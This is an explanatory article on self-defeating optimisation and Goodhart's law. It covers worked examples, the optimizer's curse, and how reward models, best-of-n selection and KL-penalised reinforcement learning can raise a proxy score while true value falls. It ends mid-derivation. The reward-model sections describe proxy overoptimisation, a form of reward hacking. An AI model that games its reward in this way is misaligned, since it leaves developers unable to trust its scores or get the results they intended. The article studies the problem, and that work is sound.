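# Self-defeating optimisation: when pushing a proxy score further costs more than it gains

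## What does it mean for optimisation to defeat itself?

People often use a score to guide their work. A school watches its exam results, a funding body counts citations, and a company that trains a language model has a second program grade the answers. These scores stand in for things that are harder to measure: education, good research and useful answers. Optimisation defeats itself when raising the score leaves people with less of what it stands for, or with a gain too small to justify what they gave up to get it.

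The *true objective* is what the people running the optimisation want, and it is usually very hard or impossible to measure. The *proxy score* is the measurable stand-in that they optimise. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard they push the proxy, measured for instance by training steps, the number of candidates they choose among, or hours of work. More pressure generally raises the proxy score, but its effect on the true objective is less certain. Further gains can stop being worth the effort well before the true objective starts to fall.

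### Ten hours of work

Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between two kinds of work. The employee spends x hours on work the manager can count, such as closing customers' complaints, and the remaining y = 10 − x hours on work nobody counts, such as repairing the faults behind the complaints. The true value of the ten hours is √x + √y, so both kinds of work matter, and the first hour of either is worth more than the fifth. The manager sees only x, so x is the proxy score. At the start, the employee spends two hours on counted work.

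| Counted hours x (proxy score) | Uncounted hours y | True value √x + √y | Change from the last hour moved | Net gain since the start, if each moved hour costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | −0.14 | −0.30 |
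| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | −0.24 | −0.59 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | −0.84 | −1.48 |

Raising x from two to five lifts the true value from 4.24 to 4.47. At five hours, a little more of either kind of work would add value at the same rate, 1/(2√5), or about 0.22 an hour. After that, each hour moved to complaints loses more value from the uncounted work than it adds from the counted work. With all ten hours on complaints, the true value is 3.16, well below the initial 4.24. The proxy score rises by exactly one with each hour moved, whether the true value is rising or falling.

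The *turning point* is the amount of pressure at which the true objective is highest, here x = 5. *Overoptimisation* is the range of pressure in which the proxy score still rises while the true objective falls, here from five hours to ten. The *proxy gap* is the proxy score minus the true objective, once both are on a common scale. In the table, x is in hours and the true value is not, so subtracting one column from the other would be meaningless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, argues that even a close numerical resemblance to the target is not enough to make a proxy useful, because its usefulness depends on how well it guides the choices actually available. A positive correlation in past data is only limited evidence of that. In the ten-hour example, someone who had only seen x move between two and four would have found a perfect rank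 correlation with true value.

### When the next gain is worth having

*Net value* is the gain in the true objective minus all the costs of obtaining it, in one unit. The rule that follows is to continue only while the next gain in true value exceeds its cost. Suppose each moved hour costs 0.05, perhaps because someone has to rearrange the rota. The step from three hours to four adds 0.07 and pays. The step from four to five adds 0.02 and does not. The best stopping place is therefore four hours, one hour short of the turning point, at a moment when both the score and the true value are still going up. (If the employee can move minutes as well as whole hours, it is about 3.9.)

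When each move costs more, the best stopping place comes earlier. At 0.10 an hour only the first move is worth making, and at 0.15 none is, so the manager should leave the rota alone. In whole hours, the best stopping place reaches the turning point only if a move costs less than about 0.02, the gain from the step between four hours and five. If the employee can move minutes instead, the two coincide only when moving them is free. The last column of the table shows that at seven counted hours the moves have cost more in total than they gained, even though the true value is still above its starting level.

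Judging each step separately works here because each gain is smaller than the one before. If a poor step makes a very good one possible, the two have to be judged together. Losses already incurred don't count in either case.

What belongs among the costs depends on the case, but the usual entries are these:

- Compute, meaning the processor time and electricity that the extra training or the extra attempts use up.
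- Labour, including the hours people spend building the score, running the optimisation and reading what comes out.
- Wrong outputs. Somebody has to find and repair a bad answer that scored well, or live with its consequences.
- Side effects on people and things outside the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point to the recommender systems of large internet platforms, which mostly optimise for clicks, watch time and similar measures, and which critics have blamed for promoting misinformation, polarisation and anger.
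- Lost usefulness of the measure. A benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, is informative while performance on it goes along with the ability it was built to detect. Once developers train on data that contains its questions, report results selectively or tune a model to its raters' tastes, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) observes, the score increasingly measures the optimisation process itself.

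The last of these is easy to leave out because the true objective may not have changed at all, even though the developers and everyone else who relied on the proxy have lost a way to measure it. The opposite mistake is to count the same loss twice. The √y term already includes the faults that go unrepaired when hours move to complaints, so a manager who also listed them as a side effect would stop moving hours too soon.

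Wasted effort and a worsening result can look alike from outside. *Don't over optimize things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Bob, who is trying to shorten Alice's journey to a hotel. A faster drive to the helipad brings it down to 57 minutes. Soon Bob is considering clearing a street as a runway for a private jet and having Alice jump with a skydiving instructor onto the hotel roof. Bob is certainly spending too much time on this, but his plans are also getting worse, because he doesn't fully understand what the journey is for. Faster planning would reduce the wasted time without making the plans any better.

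### Disappointment, standstill and loss

When people complain that a metric "stopped working", they may mean any of three different outcomes. In the mildest, the true value improves, but by less than the rise in the score led people to expect. The manager moves one hour, finds that the true value has risen by 0.14, and expects a rise of 0.41 from moving three hours. Moving three hours raises it by only 0.23. The forecast was wrong, but the decision to move the hours may still have been sound.

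In another outcome, further optimisation gains nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through a case in which the true goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the measure equals the goal plus an independent error drawn from an exponential distribution, where larger errors are steadily rarer. As selection on the measure gets stricter, the average value of the true goal among the selected options rises at first, then levels off, however high the measure climbs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law (after the economist Charles Goodhart), in which optimising the measure too far neither helps nor harms the true goal. But each further step still takes effort or resources, so net value falls from the moment the plateau begins.

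The remaining outcome is a loss, where more optimisation pressure makes the true objective worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *strong* Goodhart's law. Researchers disagree about how common it is. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that it is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, because the mismatch between what developers intend and what they get is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder result. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more reserved, stating that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target, because the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

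The ten-hour example bears on both positions. The turning point is exactly five only because the formula includes √y, so Maier and colleagues are right that a manager who knows only x cannot compute it beforehand. But a manager who occasionally pays to inspect the uncounted work could notice the fall soon after it begins, so not knowing the turning point in advance does not settle how far it is safe to push x.

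"Loss" also needs a baseline. At seven counted hours, the employee's true value is 0.09 below the peak and 0.14 above the start. Whether the push did harm depends on which baseline is used, and reports of harmful metrics often omit it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical treatment of the problem, Neth names the two losses separately. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest attainable true value minus the true value at the proxy's maximum. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value at the start minus the true value at the proxy's maximum. With all ten hours on complaints, the ideal loss is 1.31 and the actual loss is 1.08.

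The ideal loss is always at least as large as the actual loss, since no starting point is better than the best one. The actual loss can even be negative. Neth's example has two good things, happiness and beauty, whose levels h and b must satisfy 2^h + 2^b ≤ 20, and a true value of h + b. The best arrangement has each at about 3.32. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and no beauty. That same outcome is a loss of 1.75 for a person who began with three of each, a total of 6, and a gain of 0.25 for a person who began with two of each.

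Neth also considers pursuing the true goal directly, which may use up some value because someone has to find out what matters and measure it. This beats maximising the proxy exactly when the value lost is no greater than the ideal proxy loss. A way of measuring the uncounted work is therefore worth up to 1.31 to a manager who would otherwise push x all the way to ten, but at most 0.02 to one who would have stopped at four, which is only 0.02 below the peak.

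### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the quantity of money to try to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a measure of the money in an economy) that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and inflation of those years, but Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a general rule that a pattern found in past data tends to collapse when the authorities use it for control. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

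The same entry compares the remark with the Lucas critique, the economists' argument that people change their behaviour when a government changes how it controls them, so old statistical patterns stop holding. Goodhart considers the law somewhat more general, because authorities also like to be seen to meet the targets they set, and may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to claim success.

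The American psychologist Donald Campbell had the idea independently, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says Campbell had it first. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more the indicator attracts corruption and distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

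Goodhart's and Strathern's formulations describe a measure becoming a worse guide, while Campbell's also describes harm to the thing measured. A measure can become less reliable while the true objective holds steady or even improves, so the familiar slogan does not by itself imply a loss.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. (They use "overoptimization" more broadly than the definition above, to cover further optimisation that is merely ineffective.)

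*Regressional* effects occur because selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for error in the proxy. If an examiner's marks contain some luck, the top candidate out of a hundred is probably both able and lucky, and will do a little worse next time. This happens with any inexact measure, but in the simplest case the winner is still better than average, so selection still helps, though less than the scores suggest.

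*Extremal* effects arise when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship between the proxy and true value no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate on ordinary days may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so predictions of storm damage based on its highest readings will be wrong. The ten-hour case is closest to this type, because counted work and true value rise together only up to five hours.

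*Causal* effects result from intervening. For example, a planner may correctly learn where the wind blows, then build so many windmills there that they change the wind and make the planner's accurate model out of date.

*Adversarial* effects need a second party with goals of its own. In the standard example, which is historically doubtful, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a similar case, in which an algorithm trained on honest data makes predictions about people who alter their own details, at some loss to themselves, to get a more favourable prediction.

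The four often occur together, and the remedies differ. A more precise gauge reduces regressional error and does nothing about the cobras.

### How the same problem looks in machine learning

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower a measure of error or raise a measure of success. This measure is called the objective function. Maier and colleagues point out that developers can miss their aim because the objective function is an imperfect translation of what they intend, and because the trained model does not fully optimise it, given finite size, data and computing time.

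In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Many tasks have no formula for a good answer, so developers ask people or another AI model which of two answers is better, and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. The reward model's score for a new answer is then the proxy score. For mathematics or programming, developers may use a *verifier*, such as a test suite or a judge model, that accepts or rejects each answer. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*. Researchers often use the score from a stronger evaluator, called the *gold reward*, as a stand-in for the true objective.

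To say how hard they have pushed, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). Write π₀(a) for the probability of answer a under the starting policy and π(a) for its probability under the optimised one. Then

KL = Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/π₀(a)],

where the sum runs over all answers and the logarithm is natural, which makes the unit the nat. If the policy has not changed, the KL divergence is zero. If two answers began at one half each and now stand at three quarters and one quarter, it is 0.13 nats.

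Many training methods build this distance into the objective. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the objective as maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number the developer chooses. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. The penalty resembles the 0.05 an hour in the earlier example, except that no one has worked out whether a nat of distance does as much harm as the chosen β implies. Methods include the penalty because a policy close to its starting point largely keeps the abilities it had.

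*Best-of-n* involves no training. The system draws n answers from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The pressure is simply n. For the resulting distance, researchers commonly use the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the KL divergence comes from ranking answers by score. An answer's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a draw from the starting policy scores lower. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

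The argument assumes that no answer comes up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, the model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-two picks the good one three times in four, so the true distance is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. As n increases, the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where the same answer hardly ever appears twice, the formula is nearly exact at moderate n. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound in a more general setting.

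The formula gives 1.40 nats for ten answers, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand. Generating ten times as many answers takes roughly ten times the computation but adds only a little over two nats. Researchers can also use distance in nats to put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one axis. They have measured overoptimisation along this axis and found that the proxy score keeps rising as the gold reward begins to fall.

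## Does selecting for a high score just select for error?

If random measurement error determines most of the top places in a ranking, choosing among more candidates may only select bigger errors. To see how much this explains, we can write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is an option's true value and X is the error. We assume for now that X is independent of V, so good and bad options are equally likely to have any given error.

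### Normal errors

Let V and X both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with averages of zero. V has variance 1 and X has variance σ². An option that scores t and has true value v must have an error of t − v. Among options scoring t, the frequency of each v is therefore proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(t − v)²/(2σ²)).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in v gives another bell curve. Its centre is the average true value of an option that scores t:

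E[V | U = t] = t/(1 + σ²).

With σ = 1 this is t/2, so on average half of any high score is true value and half is error. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest-scoring of ten candidates has an average score of 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18, and an average true value of half that, about 1.09.

| Candidates | Average top score | Average true value of the winner | The same if scores had no error |
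|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The top score overstates the result by 1.09 with ten candidates and by 2.29 with a thousand, but the winner's true value rises in every row, so there is no turning point. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post about modelling the effect formally, argues more generally that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, maximising the proxy is still the best policy.

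That advice leaves out the resources each candidate uses. If those are worth 0.001 units of true value per candidate, going from ten candidates to a hundred uses 0.09 and gains about 0.69. Going from a hundred to a thousand uses 0.90 and gains 0.52, so net value falls even though both the score and the true value go up.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

In auctions, this overstatement is called the *winner's curse*. When several oil companies bid for a field that is worth about the same to all of them, the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and it may pay more than the field is worth. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites figures from a review. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions, the winners bid an average of $10.01 for a jar worth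 $8.00. Groups of three or four bidders made part of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money. This fits the table above, where the error in the top score grows with the number of candidates.

This can happen without competing bidders. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a single decision maker who makes unbiased estimates of the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. If three alternatives are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten alternatives, it averages 1.54. The decision maker will therefore be disappointed on average, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

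*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out in a few lines a proof that does not need normal distributions. The chosen alternative's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best alternative, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best alternative's does. That excess averages zero for the best alternative, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

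The curse weakens when the alternatives' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler spaced three true values evenly and kept the errors the same. Their 2007 correction to the original paper puts the average disappointment at 0.54 for a spacing of one and 0.21 for a spacing of two, replacing figures of 0.22 and 0.05 that came from a simulation error. The curse also weakens when the estimates share errors. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about the amount of oil, a bad guess shifts all the estimates together and has less influence on which plan is chosen.

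Researchers use these names for different measures. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that some compare the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value, while others compare it with the true value of the best option. Smith and Winkler's withdrawn figures happen to match the second definition. At a spacing of two, the decision maker picks the wrong option 8% of the time and loses about 2 when that happens, which averages 0.16 per decision. Subtracting that from 0.21, the average gap under the first definition, leaves 0.05 under the second.

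The curse also affects companies that run many experiments. Meta, for example, tests product changes on randomly chosen users. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tends to overestimate the effects of the changes it selects for launch, particularly when the experiments have little statistical power.

### A score that does not disappoint

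Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a description of how true values are thought to be distributed before anyone measures them. Bayes' rule then gives each option's *posterior mean*, its expected true value given everything known about it, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

If the prior and the description of the errors are both correct, the winner's true value equals this score on average, however many candidates there are. This is because the data determine which candidate wins, and the winner's expected true value given the data is by definition its score. In the normal example, the posterior mean is U/2, and the score and true value of the best of ten both average 1.09.

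Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so in this case the remedy corrects the forecast but the same candidate still wins. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the problem, imagined ten boxes of gold coins with an estimate printed on each. One estimate, 50, was exact. The other nine could be wrong by about 20 either way, and the highest of them was 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so choosing the box marked 60 would yield five fewer coins than choosing the one marked 50.

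Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions, and several readers of the online introduction asked where the prior should come from. A wrong prior brings the disappointment back. Suppose true values have a variance of 0.25, but an analyst believes it is 1. The analyst will multiply every score by 0.5, when the correct factor is 0.2. The best of ten will then have a forecast value of 0.86 and an actual value of 0.34. Mudd and colleagues estimate their prior from data on other experiments, which is reasonable for a company with many comparable ones.

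Reward models are harder to correct in this way. Developers fit them to judgements about ordinary pairs of answers, so the scores may be well calibrated for ordinary answers but badly wrong at the top of the range, which is where selection mostly picks from. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the highest 1% of scores nearly half the time. Training also changes which answers the policy produces, so a prior that was right for the starting policy may be wrong for the optimised one.

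### When extreme errors are common

The reassuring result for normal errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of all answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). An answer that scores t is either good with an error of t − 1 or bad with an error of t. The odds that it is good are therefore the frequency of the first error divided by the frequency of the second. The table gives these odds for three kinds of error.

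| Score | Chance the answer is good: normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a score of 10 is almost proof of quality. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides, so each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor, and raising the score above 1 gives no further evidence of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found this plateau with exponential errors. Under the Student's t distribution, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence of quality. The chance of a good answer then peaks at 76%, near a score of 2.3, and falls back towards the original 50% at higher scores.

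Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the first and last cases. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and roughly heavy-tailed in this sense, while the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the required score rises, the expected true value of the options that pass returns to the average for all options. This happens because a very high score nearly always comes from an enormous error combined with an ordinary true value. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

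El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a similar distinction with a different method. They take the top fraction α of options by score and check whether score and goal are still correlated within that group. As α shrinks, the correlation falls to zero in their weak form of Goodhart's law and turns negative in the strong form. With normal distributions, it fades extremely slowly. With a bounded goal and heavy-tailed, power-law errors, it turns negative, and the expected goal falls back to its level without selection.

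The negative correlation arises because the errors follow a power law, so the higher a threshold is, the further the errors that exceed it typically go beyond it. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the passing score, so when it does pass, it tends to pass by a wider margin. The highest scores among the passing options therefore tend to belong to the poor ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to give a rough warning that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal in the whole population. That threshold is nearly half of all options at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume a bounded goal and power-law errors, and they change a great deal if the goal also has a heavy tail. In one such case, where the error's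 tail is still thicker than the goal's, selection becomes harmful only at a strictness of about one in four million. If the goal's tail is thicker, the correlation among the top options approaches one.

Even when errors are heavy-tailed, the turning point may lie beyond any amount of selection that anyone will apply. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with up to 512 candidates. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, true value declined at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the errors are technically still heavy-tailed, but true value was still rising at 512 candidates.

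The harm is also limited if the error is independent of the true value. A better option is then at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given score or win a best-of-n contest, so the average true value of the selected options cannot fall below that of a random pick. Heavy-tailed noise can still erase all the earlier gains from selection, and obtaining the candidates also uses resources. In Neth's terms, the ideal proxy loss may be large, but the actual loss, measured from a random pick, is never positive.

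### Very high reward at almost no distance

Kwa and colleagues have a separate result about policies trained with reinforcement learning that does not assume independence. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target, however high, and any positive limit on KL divergence from that policy, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

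A policy can raise its average reward by making very rare, very highly rewarded answers a little less rare. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so that rewards above 1,000 turn up once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 15 at a distance of 0.15 nats. Larger, rarer rewards give the same gain at a smaller distance. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers also adds about 15, at a distance of about 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation one, the same gain would take at least 112 nats.

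Kwa and colleagues show that if the true value is light-tailed under the starting policy, its average must approach the starting average as the KL divergence approaches zero. A policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward with practically no change in true value, and a KL penalty does not exclude such policies. Training may not find one, however. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case the true value could grow as well.

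Best-of-n has less scope for this, because it makes an answer at most n times as likely as before. Producing those one-in-a-billion answers 1% of the time would take about ten million draws. Consistent with this limit, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that even with a class of heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

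In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model, with a KL penalty, after raising every reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This makes the tails much heavier but doesn't change the order of the answers, so best-of-n would pick the same answers as before. In training, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while a stronger evaluator's score first rose and then collapsed. The size of extreme rewards affects a method that averages rewards, even when it doesn't change the ranking.

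### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards for random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's for the Llama texts. Starling's rewards for random strings were harder to classify, but a model that writes readable text is a more realistic starting policy than one that emits random tokens.

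Sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so they also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the starting policy and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search found nothing like the theorem's enormous rewards at a small distance from the starting policy, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

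Zhang and colleagues likewise say that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, so the researchers had to make the tails heavier artificially. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and future reward models may differ.

If errors are light-tailed, as these measurements suggest, and independent of true value, more optimisation should keep helping. But in 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against small reward models eventually reduced true value. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of true value. Optimising for answers with large errors may also favour features that people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had errors with heavier tails than those of the open models.

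### When the error depends on the quality of the answer

If the errors in the earlier population of half good and half bad answers are still normal, but have a standard deviation of two for bad answers and one for good answers, an answer that scores 1 has a 69% chance of being good. That chance falls to 45% at a score of 3, which is worse than a random pick, and to under 2% at a score of 5. Bad answers still score lower on average, but their scores vary more, so they supply most of the extreme scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives the same effect for correct and incorrect answers in general.

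In Gui and colleagues' version, true value varies continuously between two limits, and the score's error is normally distributed with a spread that depends on the true value. As the number of candidates grows, the expected true value of the highest-scoring candidate approaches the level where the spread is largest. If the spread is largest for the worst answers, best-of-n approaches the worst possible answer. In one simulated case that failed this way, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

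Unbiased errors are no protection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed, and the error is normal with variance 4 for options between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet extreme scores come almost entirely from the middling options. The expected true value then stops at 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling options those close to 1 need the smallest error to reach an extreme score.)

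El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct the worst case. Their goal has an upper limit but no lower one, and the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal. Only its tail changes, and the tail is thickest for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the link between error and goal can matter more than the error's heavy tail. In its main example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, while the error follows a power law overall and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. As the required score m rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹. A larger b means a lighter tail, so the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. With b = 3 and errors of at least 1, options that score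 above 20 have an average goal of about 1/400. The covariance between score and goal in the whole population is still positive, at 1/3, so a check on ordinary options would have suggested that higher scores go with higher values of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, a stricter test than the 2024 paper's negative correlation. They also name a "benign" form, in which the correlation among top options fades while the goal keeps rising, as happens with independent normal errors. They find that correlated normal errors are benign too, provided the goal varies more than the error. When goal and error are jointly normal, the expected goal is a fixed multiple of the score, so more selection either always helps or always hurts, and there is no turning point.

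Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on real answers to five sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. The other six were all in programming. For three of them (Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B), choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a lower success rate than picking one at random, by 17, 17 and 8 percentage points. Independent error cannot make selection worse than random, however heavy its tails, so in these three cases the errors must have favoured incorrect programs. Gui and colleagues did not establish why those programs scored highly.

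## Why can a higher score make things worse, and not merely disappoint?

Independent error in the score can waste the effort spent on selection, but it makes things worse only if something links higher scores to lower true value. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* looks for the simplest model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy gives a worse result than not optimising at all. Its author found such a model surprisingly hard to build.

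The post came from Scott Garrabrant's question *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*. He asked whether climbing step by step towards a high score goes wrong in a different way from drawing options at random and keeping the best. Two respondents tested this with small neural networks. They trained one network to serve as the true objective and another to imitate it from 50 sample points, then moved a million random points uphill on the imitation for 50 steps. These points had a lower true value than random points with the same proxy score. When the respondents matched the imitation to the true function's slopes instead of its values, the result reversed. Both comparisons hold the proxy score fixed, so they show how much to trust a high score, but not whether climbing lowered the points' true value.

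### Trade-offs in a nail factory

*Constructing Goodhart* uses an old story about Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. Adding a machine affects that value only through the number of nails, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. A new mould affects both number and size, and a manager who looks only at the number will choose a mould that makes the nails too small. A proxy is safe for a given decision if the decision affects the true objective only through that proxy.

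Whether a smaller mould does harm also depends on where the factory starts. If it has been making giant nails that nobody can use, a smaller mould improves both the number of nails and their size. Most real organisations are probably past that stage, according to the post, because people quickly agree to changes that improve one measure without harming another. Once they have made all such changes, the factory is at a *Pareto-optimal* point, where improving one measure worsens another, so making more nails always means making them smaller or weaker. The true value may still rise for a while if the factory had been making too few nails, but it falls once the factory pushes the number too far.

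Two readers of the post worked out a geometric version. Someone chooses x and y inside the circle x² + y² ≤ 2 and wants a large true value, x + y, but can measure only x. They start at x = 0.5 and y = 1, where the true value is 1.5. Raising x alone takes them to the edge of the circle at x = y = 1, where the true value is 2. Up to that point, x looks like an excellent proxy, because raising it doesn't require lowering y. Beyond it, x can rise only if y falls. At the largest possible x, √2, y is zero and the true value is 1.41, which is lower than at the start.

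### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied this trade-off in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and instead drill the basic skills in the tests.

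In the model, a worker chooses an amount of measured effort t₁ and unmeasured effort t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of a little more of each kind of effort. If the measure is perfectly accurate and the worker does some of both, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂.

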